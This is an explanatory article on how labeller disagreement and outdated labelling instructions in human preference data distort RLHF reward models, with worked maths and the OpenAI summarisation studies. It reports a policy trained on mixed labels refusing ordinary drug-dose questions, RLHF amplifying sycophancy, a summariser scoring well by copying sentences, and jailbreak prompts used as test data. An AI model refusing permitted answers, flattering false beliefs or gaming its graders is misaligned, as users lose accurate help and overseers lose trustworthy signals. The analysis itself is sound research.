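# Labeller disagreement and outdated judgments in the human preference data behind reward models

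## How comparisons become a reward model, and how a label goes out of date

A reward model is a program, usually an adapted language model, that gives a numerical score to an AI system's response to a prompt. Developers train it on preference labels, which are records that a person judged one response to a prompt better than another. They then use its scores to train a second language model, the policy, which writes answers for users. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who supply the labels are usually paid, and technical papers call them annotators, raters or labellers.

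Developers turned to comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone, and because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. One weakness of the method is that labellers disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier answers. Another is that companies revise the labelling instructions, but labels collected under the old ones often stay in the dataset.

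### From a choice to a score

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers, gives an example of a comparison. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. Response A offers a courteous message with an apology and a new deadline. Response B advises the student to say they were busy and adds that professors have to deal with it. A labeller picks A, and the dataset gains one row containing the prompt, A as the "chosen" response and B as the "rejected" one.

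Some interfaces collect more than this. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint and so no ties. The researchers still reduced each answer to a binary signal before training, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert. *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice* (Zhao, 2026) describes how labellers for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

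To turn pairs into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Every response has a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns a gap of zero into a probability of 50% and a large positive gap into a probability near 100%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the judge perceives each response's score plus a random error and picks the response with the higher total. The logistic formula follows if the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the standard Gumbel distribution). Differences between labels therefore count as noise around one fixed set of scores. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference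 Data*, call this the assumption of a stable target, because with enough labels the noise averages out and the target remains. The assumption fails if the grading standard changes during the project.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. The loss for one row is

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose that partway through training the reward model scores the courteous reply 1.2 and the curt one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers the courteous reply is σ(0.8), or 69%. The labeller did prefer it, so the loss is −ln 0.69, about 0.37. If the labeller had picked the curt reply, the loss would have been −ln 0.31, about 1.17. The size of the loss's slope determines how strongly a label pushes on the gap, and it is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. In this example, a label that contradicts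 the model's current ordering therefore pushes more than twice as hard as one that confirms it. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding 10 to every score would leave every probability unchanged.

If ten people label the same pair and seven choose A, the total loss is lowest where σ(gap) equals 0.7. The labellers' split therefore sets the best gap between the scores, here ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A single row with a soft label (a training target of 0.7 in place of a winner) has the same optimum. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap is best for that pair. Only the rest of the data and a short training run limit the gap. According to Lambert's textbook, the most common practice is a single pass through the data. The arithmetic is the same whether the three dissenters had different tastes or followed outdated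 instructions.

In the last stage, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy departs from the starting model. Zeng and colleagues give the exact formula for the best trade-off between reward and penalty when the reward model is fixed. The trained policy's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where r is the response's score and β is the weight of the penalty. If the starting model was equally likely to write A or B, and A scores 0.8 higher, the trained policy favours A by 2.2 to 1 with β = 1 and by nearly 3,000 to 1 with β = 0.1. The policy can therefore choose A over B almost every time, even when the reward model predicts that only 69% of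 judges prefer A.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the policy on the chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. It depends on the labels just as much, and Zhao notes that it leaves developers no reward model to check for biases.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of how far two labellers agree is raw agreement, the share of items to which they gave the same label. It makes no allowance for luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two labellers, does:

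κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two labellers chose independently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) computes p_e by multiplying the two labellers' rates of use for each category and adding up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

Take 100 invented pairs, each with a longer and a shorter response, and two labellers who judge all of them.

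| | Labeller 2 prefers longer | Labeller 2 prefers shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 prefers longer | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Labeller 1 prefers shorter | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The labellers agree on 65 + 5 = 70 pairs, so p_o is 0.70. Each picks the longer response 80% of the time, so p_e is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore 0.02 / 0.32, or about 0.06. Two people who picked the longer response at the same rate without reading anything would agree almost as often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 0.6 as the usual minimum for acceptable agreement, although James (2026) cautions in *Counting on Consensus* that researchers do not all accept such thresholds.

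A low kappa can also mislead. When one label dominates, chance agreement is high, so kappa may be small even though the judges nearly always match. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives raw percentages alongside the corrected figures for this reason. Kappa for preference labels also depends on how the choices are coded. Suppose the software shuffles which response appears on the left, and an analyst codes the same 100 choices as "left" or "right". Each labeller now picks each side about half the time, so chance agreement drops to 50% and kappa is about 0.4. Both values are correct, but the lower one measures agreement beyond a shared preference for length, while the higher one measures agreement beyond random choice.

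Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead. Its formula is 1 − D_o/D_e, in which D_o stands for how much the labellers actually disagreed and D_e for how much they would disagree by chance. Alpha allows any number of labellers and missing labels, which suits preference data because a labeller often sees only a small part of the dataset. On a graded scale, it can also treat a small difference between ratings as less serious than a reversed preference. For the table above, alpha is about 0.07, slightly different from kappa because it pools the two labellers' choices and corrects for sample size.

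None of these statistics can detect a label that is out of date, because two labellers who carefully apply the same superseded instructions can still reach a kappa of 1.

### Disagreement, inconsistency and outdated labels

Disagreement means that different people give different labels to the same item. In a classroom exercise from Zhao's lecture, students compare two explanations of opportunity cost for a high-school pupil. One is long and formal, and the other uses the price of a lunch and takes three short sentences. A student who values completeness may pick the long one, and a student who values brevity may pick the short one, and neither has made a mistake. Such splits are common in real data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found them in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a public dataset.

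Inconsistency means that one person gives different labels to the same or an equivalent item. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report a case from PRISM, a dataset in which people score AI responses on a 100-point scale. One participant three times saw the greeting "Hello" answered with a routine offer of help, and scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that the participant had no real preference about the exchange and answered because the task required an answer.

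An outdated label was right when the labeller gave it, but a careful labeller would give a different one today. The most obvious cause is a change in the facts. For example, a prompt from August 2022 might ask who the British monarch is, with one response naming Elizabeth II and another naming Charles III. The labeller would rightly choose Elizabeth II. Within weeks Charles III was the correct answer, but the dataset would still mark the Elizabeth II response as better.

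A label can also go out of date because the grading standard changed. Suppose a company's instructions tell labellers to favour thorough answers, and a labeller prefers six paragraphs on how to boil an egg to a two-line reply. Two months later the company adds a rule against padding. The same labeller, comparing the same two responses, should now pick the short one. Standards can shift even within a single purchase of data. Lambert's textbook describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the first weeks used for calibration while buyer and vendor narrow down what they want. Standards can also shift while the written rules stay the same, because a judge may gradually become stricter or more lenient, which is called rater drift. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert lists drift during and after labelling among the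 reasons why classical utility theory fits RLHF poorly.

Labels also go out of date, less directly, when models' responses improve. The "chosen" response in a pair only had to beat the alternative. A summary with one invented fact beats a summary with three. Once models write summaries with none, that comparison still holds, but the winner no longer represents good work. An absolute rating is affected more, because a summary that got four points out of five against the models of its day might get two now. The reward model also has to score responses that are better than any in its training data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, contains responses from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. Zhao makes the same point about projects that collect labels in rounds, since the quality of the responses changes as the policy improves. Developers therefore prefer to collect comparisons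 on outputs from the current family of models, which the textbook calls "on-policy" data.

A single pair of conflicting answers may not show whether a person's preferences changed or the person answered inconsistently. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a test that trains a model on a person's answers from one session and measures its errors on that person's later sessions. If the person's preferences have changed since the first session, the errors should rise in the later ones. Erratic answering alone would raise the errors by about the same amount in every session.

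### What datasets record and omit

That test requires knowing who gave each answer and when, which many public datasets don't record. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, whose layout became a de facto standard, consists of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that researchers usually have these fields, often have timestamps, cannot count on labeller identities, and almost never learn about workload or what a labeller had seen earlier in the day. Ghafouri and colleagues are less optimistic about the availability of time information. They chose to study PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, because more widely used datasets lack the repeated items or the time information their checks require. Even a timestamp has limited use unless the dataset also records which version of the instructions applied on that date.

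Two rows in a dataset may have the same prompt and the same two responses but opposite choices. If labeller identities are missing, an analyst cannot tell whether two people disagreed or one person chose inconsistently. If the date and the version of the instructions are missing too, the analyst cannot tell whether the older row is obsolete. A developer might handle each case differently, keeping both labels where people differ in taste, collecting repeat judgments where one person is inconsistent, and relabelling or deleting the older row where the instructions have changed.

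Some datasets provide more information. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons with four labels each, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) used it to train reward models, with labels that could be grouped by person and a record of how strongly each person felt. HelpSteer3-Preference comes with its labelling guidelines and has three to five people score each item, but it merges their scores into one overall label by averaging the three that agree most and rounding to a whole number. Under that rule, scores of 2, 2, 1, −1 and −2, where a minus sign favours the other response, become a 2, which doesn't show that two people preferred the other response.

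Readers also need the labelling instructions to know what a split vote means. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces the Community Alignment dataset, prints the exact wording its labellers saw. The instructions asked for their own opinions and gave no external rubric, so a split vote in that dataset reflects a difference of opinion. In a project with a detailed rubric, the same split might mean that one labeller made an error.

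Commercial developers disclose the least. According to an analysis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting on their labellers' backgrounds or training after 2022. Lambert's textbook says that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Developers normally keep their labelling instructions private. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy.

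## What a change of grading standard does to a reward model in theory

If a developer trains on undated labels after the grading standard changes, the data mixes labels from the old and new standards. The reward model learns a weighted average of the two, and the policy may then follow the old standard almost all the time.

### Pooling labels from two standards

Suppose a company at first tells labellers to prefer a refusal when a user asks about drug doses, and later tells them to prefer a careful answer. Under the old rule labellers pick the refusal 80% of the time, and under the new rule they pick it 20% of the time. If a share q of the labels for such pairs follows the old rule, a randomly chosen label favours the refusal with probability

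p = q × 0.8 + (1 − q) × 0.2

The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals p, for the same reason that seven votes out of ten lead to a prediction of 70%. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove more generally that training minimises the mismatch between the pooled probabilities and the model's predictions, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If some set of scores can reproduce all the pooled probabilities, training on unlimited data recovers them exactly.

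With q = 0.6, p is 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56. The reward model therefore scores the refusal higher by ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24, although only one in five labellers would choose it under the current rule.

The policy widens the gap. Its optimal probabilities are proportional to the starting model's times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty weight. If the starting model was equally likely to refuse or answer and β is 0.1, a reward difference of 0.24 makes the odds of a refusal e^(0.24/0.1), or about 11 to 1, so the policy refuses about 92% of the time.

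| Share of old-rule labels (q) | Labels favouring the refusal | Score gap | Policy's odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | −1.39 | about 1,000,000 to 1 for the answer |
| 0.3 | 38% | −0.49 | about 130 to 1 for the answer |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | even |
| 0.6 | 56% | 0.24 | about 11 to 1 for the refusal |
| 1 | 80% | 1.39 | about 1,000,000 to 1 for the refusal |

The turning point is at q = 0.5 only because the two rules mirror each other. If labellers had picked the refusal 95% of the time under the old rule, the scores would tie when old labels made up 40% of the data. If they had also still picked the refusal 40% of the time under the new rule, the scores would tie at 18%.

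The relevant q is the share of old labels among pairs of this kind, which may differ from their share of the whole dataset. A company that collected most of its medical prompts in its first months could have a high q for drug doses and a low q overall. Adding new labels also lowers q slowly. With 600 old labels and 400 new ones, the company needs 200 more new labels to reach a tie (q = 0.5) and 1,000 more to bring q down to 0.3.

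The derivation assumes that nothing in the prompt or the responses reveals which period a label comes from. If the older pairs were written by an older model with a recognisable style, the reward model could learn the old rule for that style and the new rule for current responses, which would do less damage. The exact figures also hold only if the reward model fits the pooled probabilities closely, and the gaps may be smaller after a short training run.

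### Random errors

If every label follows the new rule but labellers click the wrong response 30% of the time, the share of labels favouring the refusal rises from 20% to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38%. The answer still scores higher, but by less. An error rate e that is equal in both directions multiplies the share's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e, so the preference keeps its direction as long as e is below one half. Blind guessing gives an error rate of one half, so carelessness of this kind cannot reverse a preference.

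On this pair, replacing 30% of the labels with old-rule labels would have the same effect as the errors, because the old rule reverses the new rule's ranking. But old labels can make up more than half of the data, as in the worked example. They also distort only the pairs on which the two rules disagree, whereas random clicks weaken preferences on every kind of pair. A dataset can therefore have a low overall error rate and still favour the wrong response on nearly every question about drug doses.

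Collecting more labels in the same proportions solves neither problem, because it reduces the sampling error around 38% or 56% without changing the figure itself. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk draw a similar distinction from earlier work on neural networks, which often tolerate a good deal of random label corruption but learn errors that are consistently in the same direction.

Errors are harmless in this sense only if they are equally likely in both directions. Suppose hurried labellers mistakenly pick the refusal in 40% of the cases where they would otherwise pick the answer, perhaps because it is shorter to read, and never make the opposite mistake. The refusal's share rises from 20% to 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 52%, so the preference reverses even though the rules haven't changed.

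### Why ordinary quality checks miss the change

Raw agreement between labellers is a common check. Two labellers who both follow the old rule agree on the drug-dose pair with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and so do two who both follow the new rule. A company that checks agreement every week would therefore see the same figure before and after the change.

Two labellers from different periods agree only 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, well below the 50% that coin tosses would produce. A developer can measure this rate only by giving old items to current labellers. When q is 0.6, two labellers chosen at random from the whole project agree about 51% of the time. That is the chance rate for people who pick the refusal 56% of the time, so kappa is zero, and a developer might conclude that the item is simply hard.

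Testing the reward model on held-out labels can lead a developer to select the outdated model if those labels come from the same mixture. A model that scores the refusal higher matches 56% of the mixed labels, while a model that follows the new rule matches 44%. On fresh labels under the new rule, the figures would be 20% and 80%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same objection to testing a reward model on labels from the population whose bias is in question.

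### What one undated label per item cannot show

If each item has a single label with no date or labeller identity, analysing items one at a time cannot reveal the two standards. A pooled figure of 56% could come from the two opposed rules in the example, or from a population in which every labeller picks the refusal 56% of the time. It could also come from a population in which 88% of labellers have no preference and pick at random because the interface requires a choice, while the other 12% favour the refusal.

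Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous single labels cannot separate such cases. They code one choice as +1 and the other as −1, then take the average label each labeller would give if asked about the item many times. The variance of these averages across labellers, τ, measures persistent disagreement. In the example, old-rule labellers average 0.6 and new-rule labellers average −0.6, so τ is about 0.35. If every labeller instead picked the refusal 56% of the time, τ would be 0. The pooled figure of 56% is compatible with any τ from 0 to 0.99. When two situations produce the same pooled figures, any test to tell them apart using such labels will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however many labels it uses.

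Repeated labels from the same people resolve part of the ambiguity. Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person contradicts their own earlier label, equals τ/2. In the example, two randomly chosen labellers disagree 49% of the time, and one labeller who answers twice under the same rule gives different answers 32% of the time. The difference is 17 points, about half of the example's τ of 0.35. In the uniformly undecided population, both rates would be 49%.

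This method depends on the labeller keeping the same standard and judging afresh the second time. If labellers remember their first answer, they contradict themselves less and τ looks too large. If the rules change between the two sessions, the same labeller gives opposite answers 68% of the time, which an analyst could mistake for extreme carelessness. Even with a correct τ, an analyst could not tell what caused a split, because Saravanan and colleagues count differences in both rubrics and values as persistent disagreement.

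Labellers can show that they have no preference only if they can abstain or declare a tie. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to rate each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. For 85 of 107 prompts, more than one response was acceptable to at least two of the three people assigned to the prompt. A forced choice would have hidden this, so the problem seems to arise in practice.

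Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data. They simulated items that called for averaging out noise, personalising the model, or asking people again. A rule that used only 512 anonymous labels per item chose among these actions with close to chance accuracy. Only a combination of data that included both repeated labels and abstentions reliably identified all three. Guaranteeing a 95% chance of success in the worst case, with the simulation's thresholds, would take roughly 36,000 single labels and 9,000 repeated pairs for one item. Real datasets have only a handful of labels per item, so an analyst would have to combine evidence across items.

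Combining items can also get around the impossibility result, at least in principle. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that if each person in a population follows one of two Bradley-Terry score tables, exact choice probabilities across many items determine both tables, except in rare special cases. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, cites an explicit example of such an exception from 2019. The proof also assumes that the analyst knows the choice probabilities, which one label per pair cannot supply. The problem also arises in training without a reward model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, describes work on direct preference optimization that recommends a third answer option because two-way choices can mix up the preferences of different groups.

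### Hidden context and the Borda count

The calculations so far concern one pair of responses, while *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) considers many responses at once. It defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. Its examples include the labeller's identity, the date of the comparison and the criterion the labeller applied. A change of instructions is also hidden context if the dataset does not record it.

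They prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points based on their rank on each ballot. The table extends the drug-dose example to three responses and again assumes that 60% of labels follow the old rule.

| Comparison | Old rule | New rule | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
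| Refusal beats careful answer | 80% | 20% | 56% |
| Refusal beats blunt answer | 94% | 20% | 64% |
| Careful answer beats blunt answer | 80% | 50% | 68% |

The Borda counts are about 60% for the refusal, 56% for the careful answer and 34% for the blunt one. So the reward model ranks the refusal first, although it comes last under the new rule.

No single set of scores can reproduce the pooled column. The 56% and 68% imply score gaps of 0.24 and 0.75, which add up to a gap of about 1 between the refusal and the blunt answer. A gap of that size predicts a 73% preference for the refusal, but the pooled figure is 64%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is not in general a Bradley-Terry model, even if each person's preferences fit one perfectly. The trained scores are then a compromise that depends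 on how often each pair appears in the data.

The choice of comparisons can therefore decide which standard the trained model follows. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user, who could also represent labellers following two different rules. One type scores three responses 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them 3, 9 and 4. When the third response makes up 2% of the alternatives in the dataset, the trained policy favours the second response over the first. At 4%, it favours the first. Unlimited data would not remove this effect. They analyse direct preference optimization, but say that similar conclusions hold for RLHF.

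Pooling also loses information about how much a choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most labels disfavour this information, so the reward model scores it low, even though it matters a lot to the few students who need it. They prove that no method can always use such comparisons to rank answers correctly by average benefit.

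They also identify a case in which hidden context does not harm the ranking. If hidden context adds an independent random amount to the value of each response, and these amounts all come from the same well-behaved distribution, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. A change in the rule on refusals does not meet that condition, because it raises or lowers the value of all refusals together.

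An experiment in the same paper shows the effect of mixing criteria in real data. Labellers judged half the comparisons in HH-RLHF by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the full dataset, then tested them on pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful. The harmful responses came from jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful response higher, and how often it agreed with labellers about which response to a harmless question was more helpful.

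| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Match with helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both halves lies between the other two on each measure, as a weighted average would suggest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that predict a spread of scores for each response. In one version, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combination. A developer can treat a drop like this as a warning that a dataset mixes standards, but cannot tell from it what the standards are. The two criteria were in use at the same time, so the experiment is only an analogy for a rule that changed over time.

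The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data, a model free to give any score to any response, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and the same mix of hidden contexts for every pair. Labelling projects can easily violate the last assumption, since labellers under the old rule often compared responses from older models. The share of old labels then varies from pair to pair, so a single Borda count with a fixed q no longer describes the result.

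### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that standards can shift under unchanged instructions because long periods of stressful or distressing work change what labellers prefer. They expect strained labellers to favour responses that acknowledge the user's feelings at once and validate them without conditions. Let p₀ be the usual probability of preferring such a response, f the fraction of labels given under strain, and δ the shift in preference that strain causes. The pooled probability is

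p̄ = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

This is the pooling formula in another notation. The drug-dose example corresponds to p₀ = 0.2, f = 0.6 and δ = 0.6. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use much smaller illustrative values. If 20% of labels come from strained labellers and strain shifts their preference by 15 points, fδ is 0.03. An even split becomes 53%, and the score gap grows by

Δr = ln(0.53/0.47) − ln(0.50/0.50) ≈ 0.12

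The policy's odds of writing the favoured response are then multiplied by e^(Δr/β), which is about 3.3 at β = 0.1.

The hypothesis also concerns groups. Labellers at the same vendor may share schedules, policies and exposure to disturbing material, so their preferences could shift together. They would then agree with each other, and an agreement check would not reveal the shift. Such correlation leaves the average shift fδ unchanged, since that survives even when labellers are independent, but it makes the shift harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction from survey statistics:

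effective number of labels = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of labellers, each giving one label, n is the number of labellers in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between labels within a cluster. With 1,000 labellers in clusters of 200 and ρ = 0.1, the data give about as much information as 48 independent labels. The standard error of an estimated preference rate near 50% rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points, so an auditor would have little chance of detecting a 3-point shift.

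Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data yet to support the hypothesis. Nobody has directly measured ρ among RLHF labellers, and public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Directly testing whether exposure changes labellers' preferences would require records that companies keep private. The proposed pilot study would compare three versions of an open language model on 200 prompts, but it would only check whether the measures of emotional style work.

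The argument fails if the effects of strain are independent and cancel out, since they would add only ordinary noise. Label distributions that stayed stable after adjusting for changes in topics, models and instructions would also count against it. Even if the labels did shift, the effect might fade during later stages of training.

### How optimisation amplifies bias in the labels

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study how a bias in the scores changes the policy. Their subject is sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief, but their main theorem applies to any property of a response, including whether it is a refusal. Under ideal training, the frequency of the property changes by

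covariance of the property with e^(r/β) / average of e^(r/β)

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's responses. (Shapira and colleagues use the symbol β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so a larger β in their formulas means stronger optimisation.) The property becomes more common if the responses that have it tend to get more weight than those that lack it.

The size of the change also depends on the starting model. In the drug-dose example, a starting model that refuses 50% of the time ends up refusing about 92% of the time. One that refuses 1% of the time ends up at about 10%, and one that never refuses does not change. An outdated preference for refusals therefore has the most effect when the starting model is split between refusing and answering.

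When optimisation is weak, whether a property becomes more or less common depends only on the average scores of responses with and without it. When optimisation is strong, a few extreme scores can outweigh those averages. Refusals could become more common even if they score lower on average than answers, as long as a few of them score extremely high.

Shapira and colleagues trace a difference in average scores back to the labels. Only comparisons between a response with the property and one without it can create the difference. For each such pair, they take the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often labellers prefer the response with the property, and then average the results. If scores can reproduce the labellers' preferences exactly, responses with the property score higher on average exactly when the average log-odds is positive. It can be negative even if most labellers prefer the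 response with the property in most pairs. Suppose the property is refusal, and labellers prefer the refusal 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is about −0.1 and the refusals score lower on average.

If the scores can only approximate the preferences, the result still holds when the bias is large compared with the error. For instance, if all the relevant probabilities lie between 20% and 80% and the average log-odds are 0.24, refusals are guaranteed a higher average score as long as the model's mean error is below about 4 percentage points.

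To test the last step, from scores to behaviour, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then sampled several responses from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more responses increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. The experiment supports the link between scores and behaviour, but it did not manipulate any labels, so the link between labellers' bias and scores still rests on the theory.

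The theory assumes unlimited preference data and exact optimisation, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training may alter the predicted effects. But amplification does not depend on errors in the reward model. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a reward model that correctly reflects a 51% to 49% split. A policy that maximises reward with no penalty always gives the majority's response. With a penalty, the starting model's tendencies still affect the result. If it favoured refusals 3 to 1 and β is 1, the 56% preference from the drug-dose example raises those odds to about 3.8 to 1. Xiao and colleagues add that stopping training early cannot entirely remove this kind of bias, because training moves towards a biased optimum.

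## Documented changes of labelling instructions in real projects

The harm from mixed standards depends on how often standards change during a project and what developers do with the labels they already have. Most of the public evidence comes from papers in which developers describe their own labelling, often in an appendix. They know the work first-hand but choose what to report, and none of the projects below trained the same model with and without a change of standard. These papers can therefore show that a standard changed, and sometimes what happened to the old labels, but rarely how much the change affected the final model.

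### Two summarisation projects at OpenAI, 2019 and 2020

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers from Scale AI picked the best of four summaries. The researchers instructed them to look for summaries that were useful, accurate and understandable on their own, and to penalise information that was not in the original. The instructions did not mention copying.

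The trained model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers still preferred its output to the human-written summary for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. An even cruder method, which took the first three sentences of the text, beat the human-written summary for 97% of the posts and 89% of the articles.

Labellers preferred copied sentences partly because a copied sentence is usually true. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 post summaries and 30 article summaries from each model. The copying model was accurate on 26 posts and 29 articles, while GPT-2 before this training was accurate on six of each. But accuracy could not explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The researchers concluded that the labellers were judging by a different notion of quality from the one the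 model was meant to learn. They suspected that some labellers mainly checked for copying because it is a fast way to confirm that a summary is accurate.

The agreement rates also suggest a gap between researchers and labellers. Random guessing among four options would give 25% agreement. Two of the researchers agreed with each other on 61% of the Reddit items, but a researcher and a labeller agreed on only 38%, according to a table in the appendix. The main text gives the researcher-labeller rate as 46%, which is the table's figure for two labellers, so one of the two passages must be wrong, but both figures are well below 61%.

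In Ziegler and colleagues' project, the labellers' standard differed from the researchers' from the start, and it also changed over time. In an earlier version, labellers rated outputs from 1 to 10, and their scores drifted during training because they adjusted to the changing quality of the model's output. The final version used comparisons instead. Comparisons remove this kind of drift, since a stricter labeller is stricter with every option, but they do not prevent a change in what the labeller values. The appendix has no figures for the drift and no account of what happened to the old ratings.

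The quality checks also became outdated. Scale AI mixed in test items on which trusted labellers had agreed, and built them from the original model's output. As the model changed during training, its new responses became distinguishable from the test items. Labels arrived continuously during training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times on all the labels collected so far. They often noticed a fall in label quality only after a training run had finished.

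A coding error showed how directly a labelling instruction can affect the policy. In another task, labellers picked the happiest continuation of a passage from a book, and their instructions told them to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A bug then reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, and the second reversal kept the text fluent. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

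In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues repeated the Reddit work with closer supervision. They collected labels in large batches between training runs, which gave them time to check quality. New labellers practised on a shared set of items, and for some items they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The instructions listed six criteria in rough order of importance, starting with whether the summary captures the essence of the post. Labellers could ask questions in a chat room or during office hours, and the team dismissed those who performed worst.

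Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Each choice was between two summaries, so guessing would give 50% agreement and the raw figures are not comparable with those of 2019. Using the guessing rate as chance agreement in the kappa formula allows a rough comparison.

| Reddit summaries | 2019, four options | 2020, two options |
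|---|---|---|
| Researcher and researcher | 61%, corrected 0.48 | 73%, corrected 0.46 |
| Researcher and labeller | 38%, corrected 0.17 | 77%, corrected 0.54 |

The researchers agreed with each other about as much in both projects, so the task probably had not become much easier. In the later project, the labellers' judgments were closer to the researchers' standard. Training is probably the cause, although the labellers and the summaries also differed between the projects.

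Labellers' opinions of copied text also changed, at least for Reddit posts. In 2019, labellers almost always preferred a post's first three sentences, but Stiennon and colleagues report that simple extracts did poorly in their 2020 work. Some of the difference may be because the 2020 team restricted the dataset to posts with human-written summaries of a certain length. For news articles, the new labellers still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries, and the researchers generally agreed with them when they checked. Some of the 2019 judgments that looked poor may therefore have been fair assessments of weak human-written summaries.

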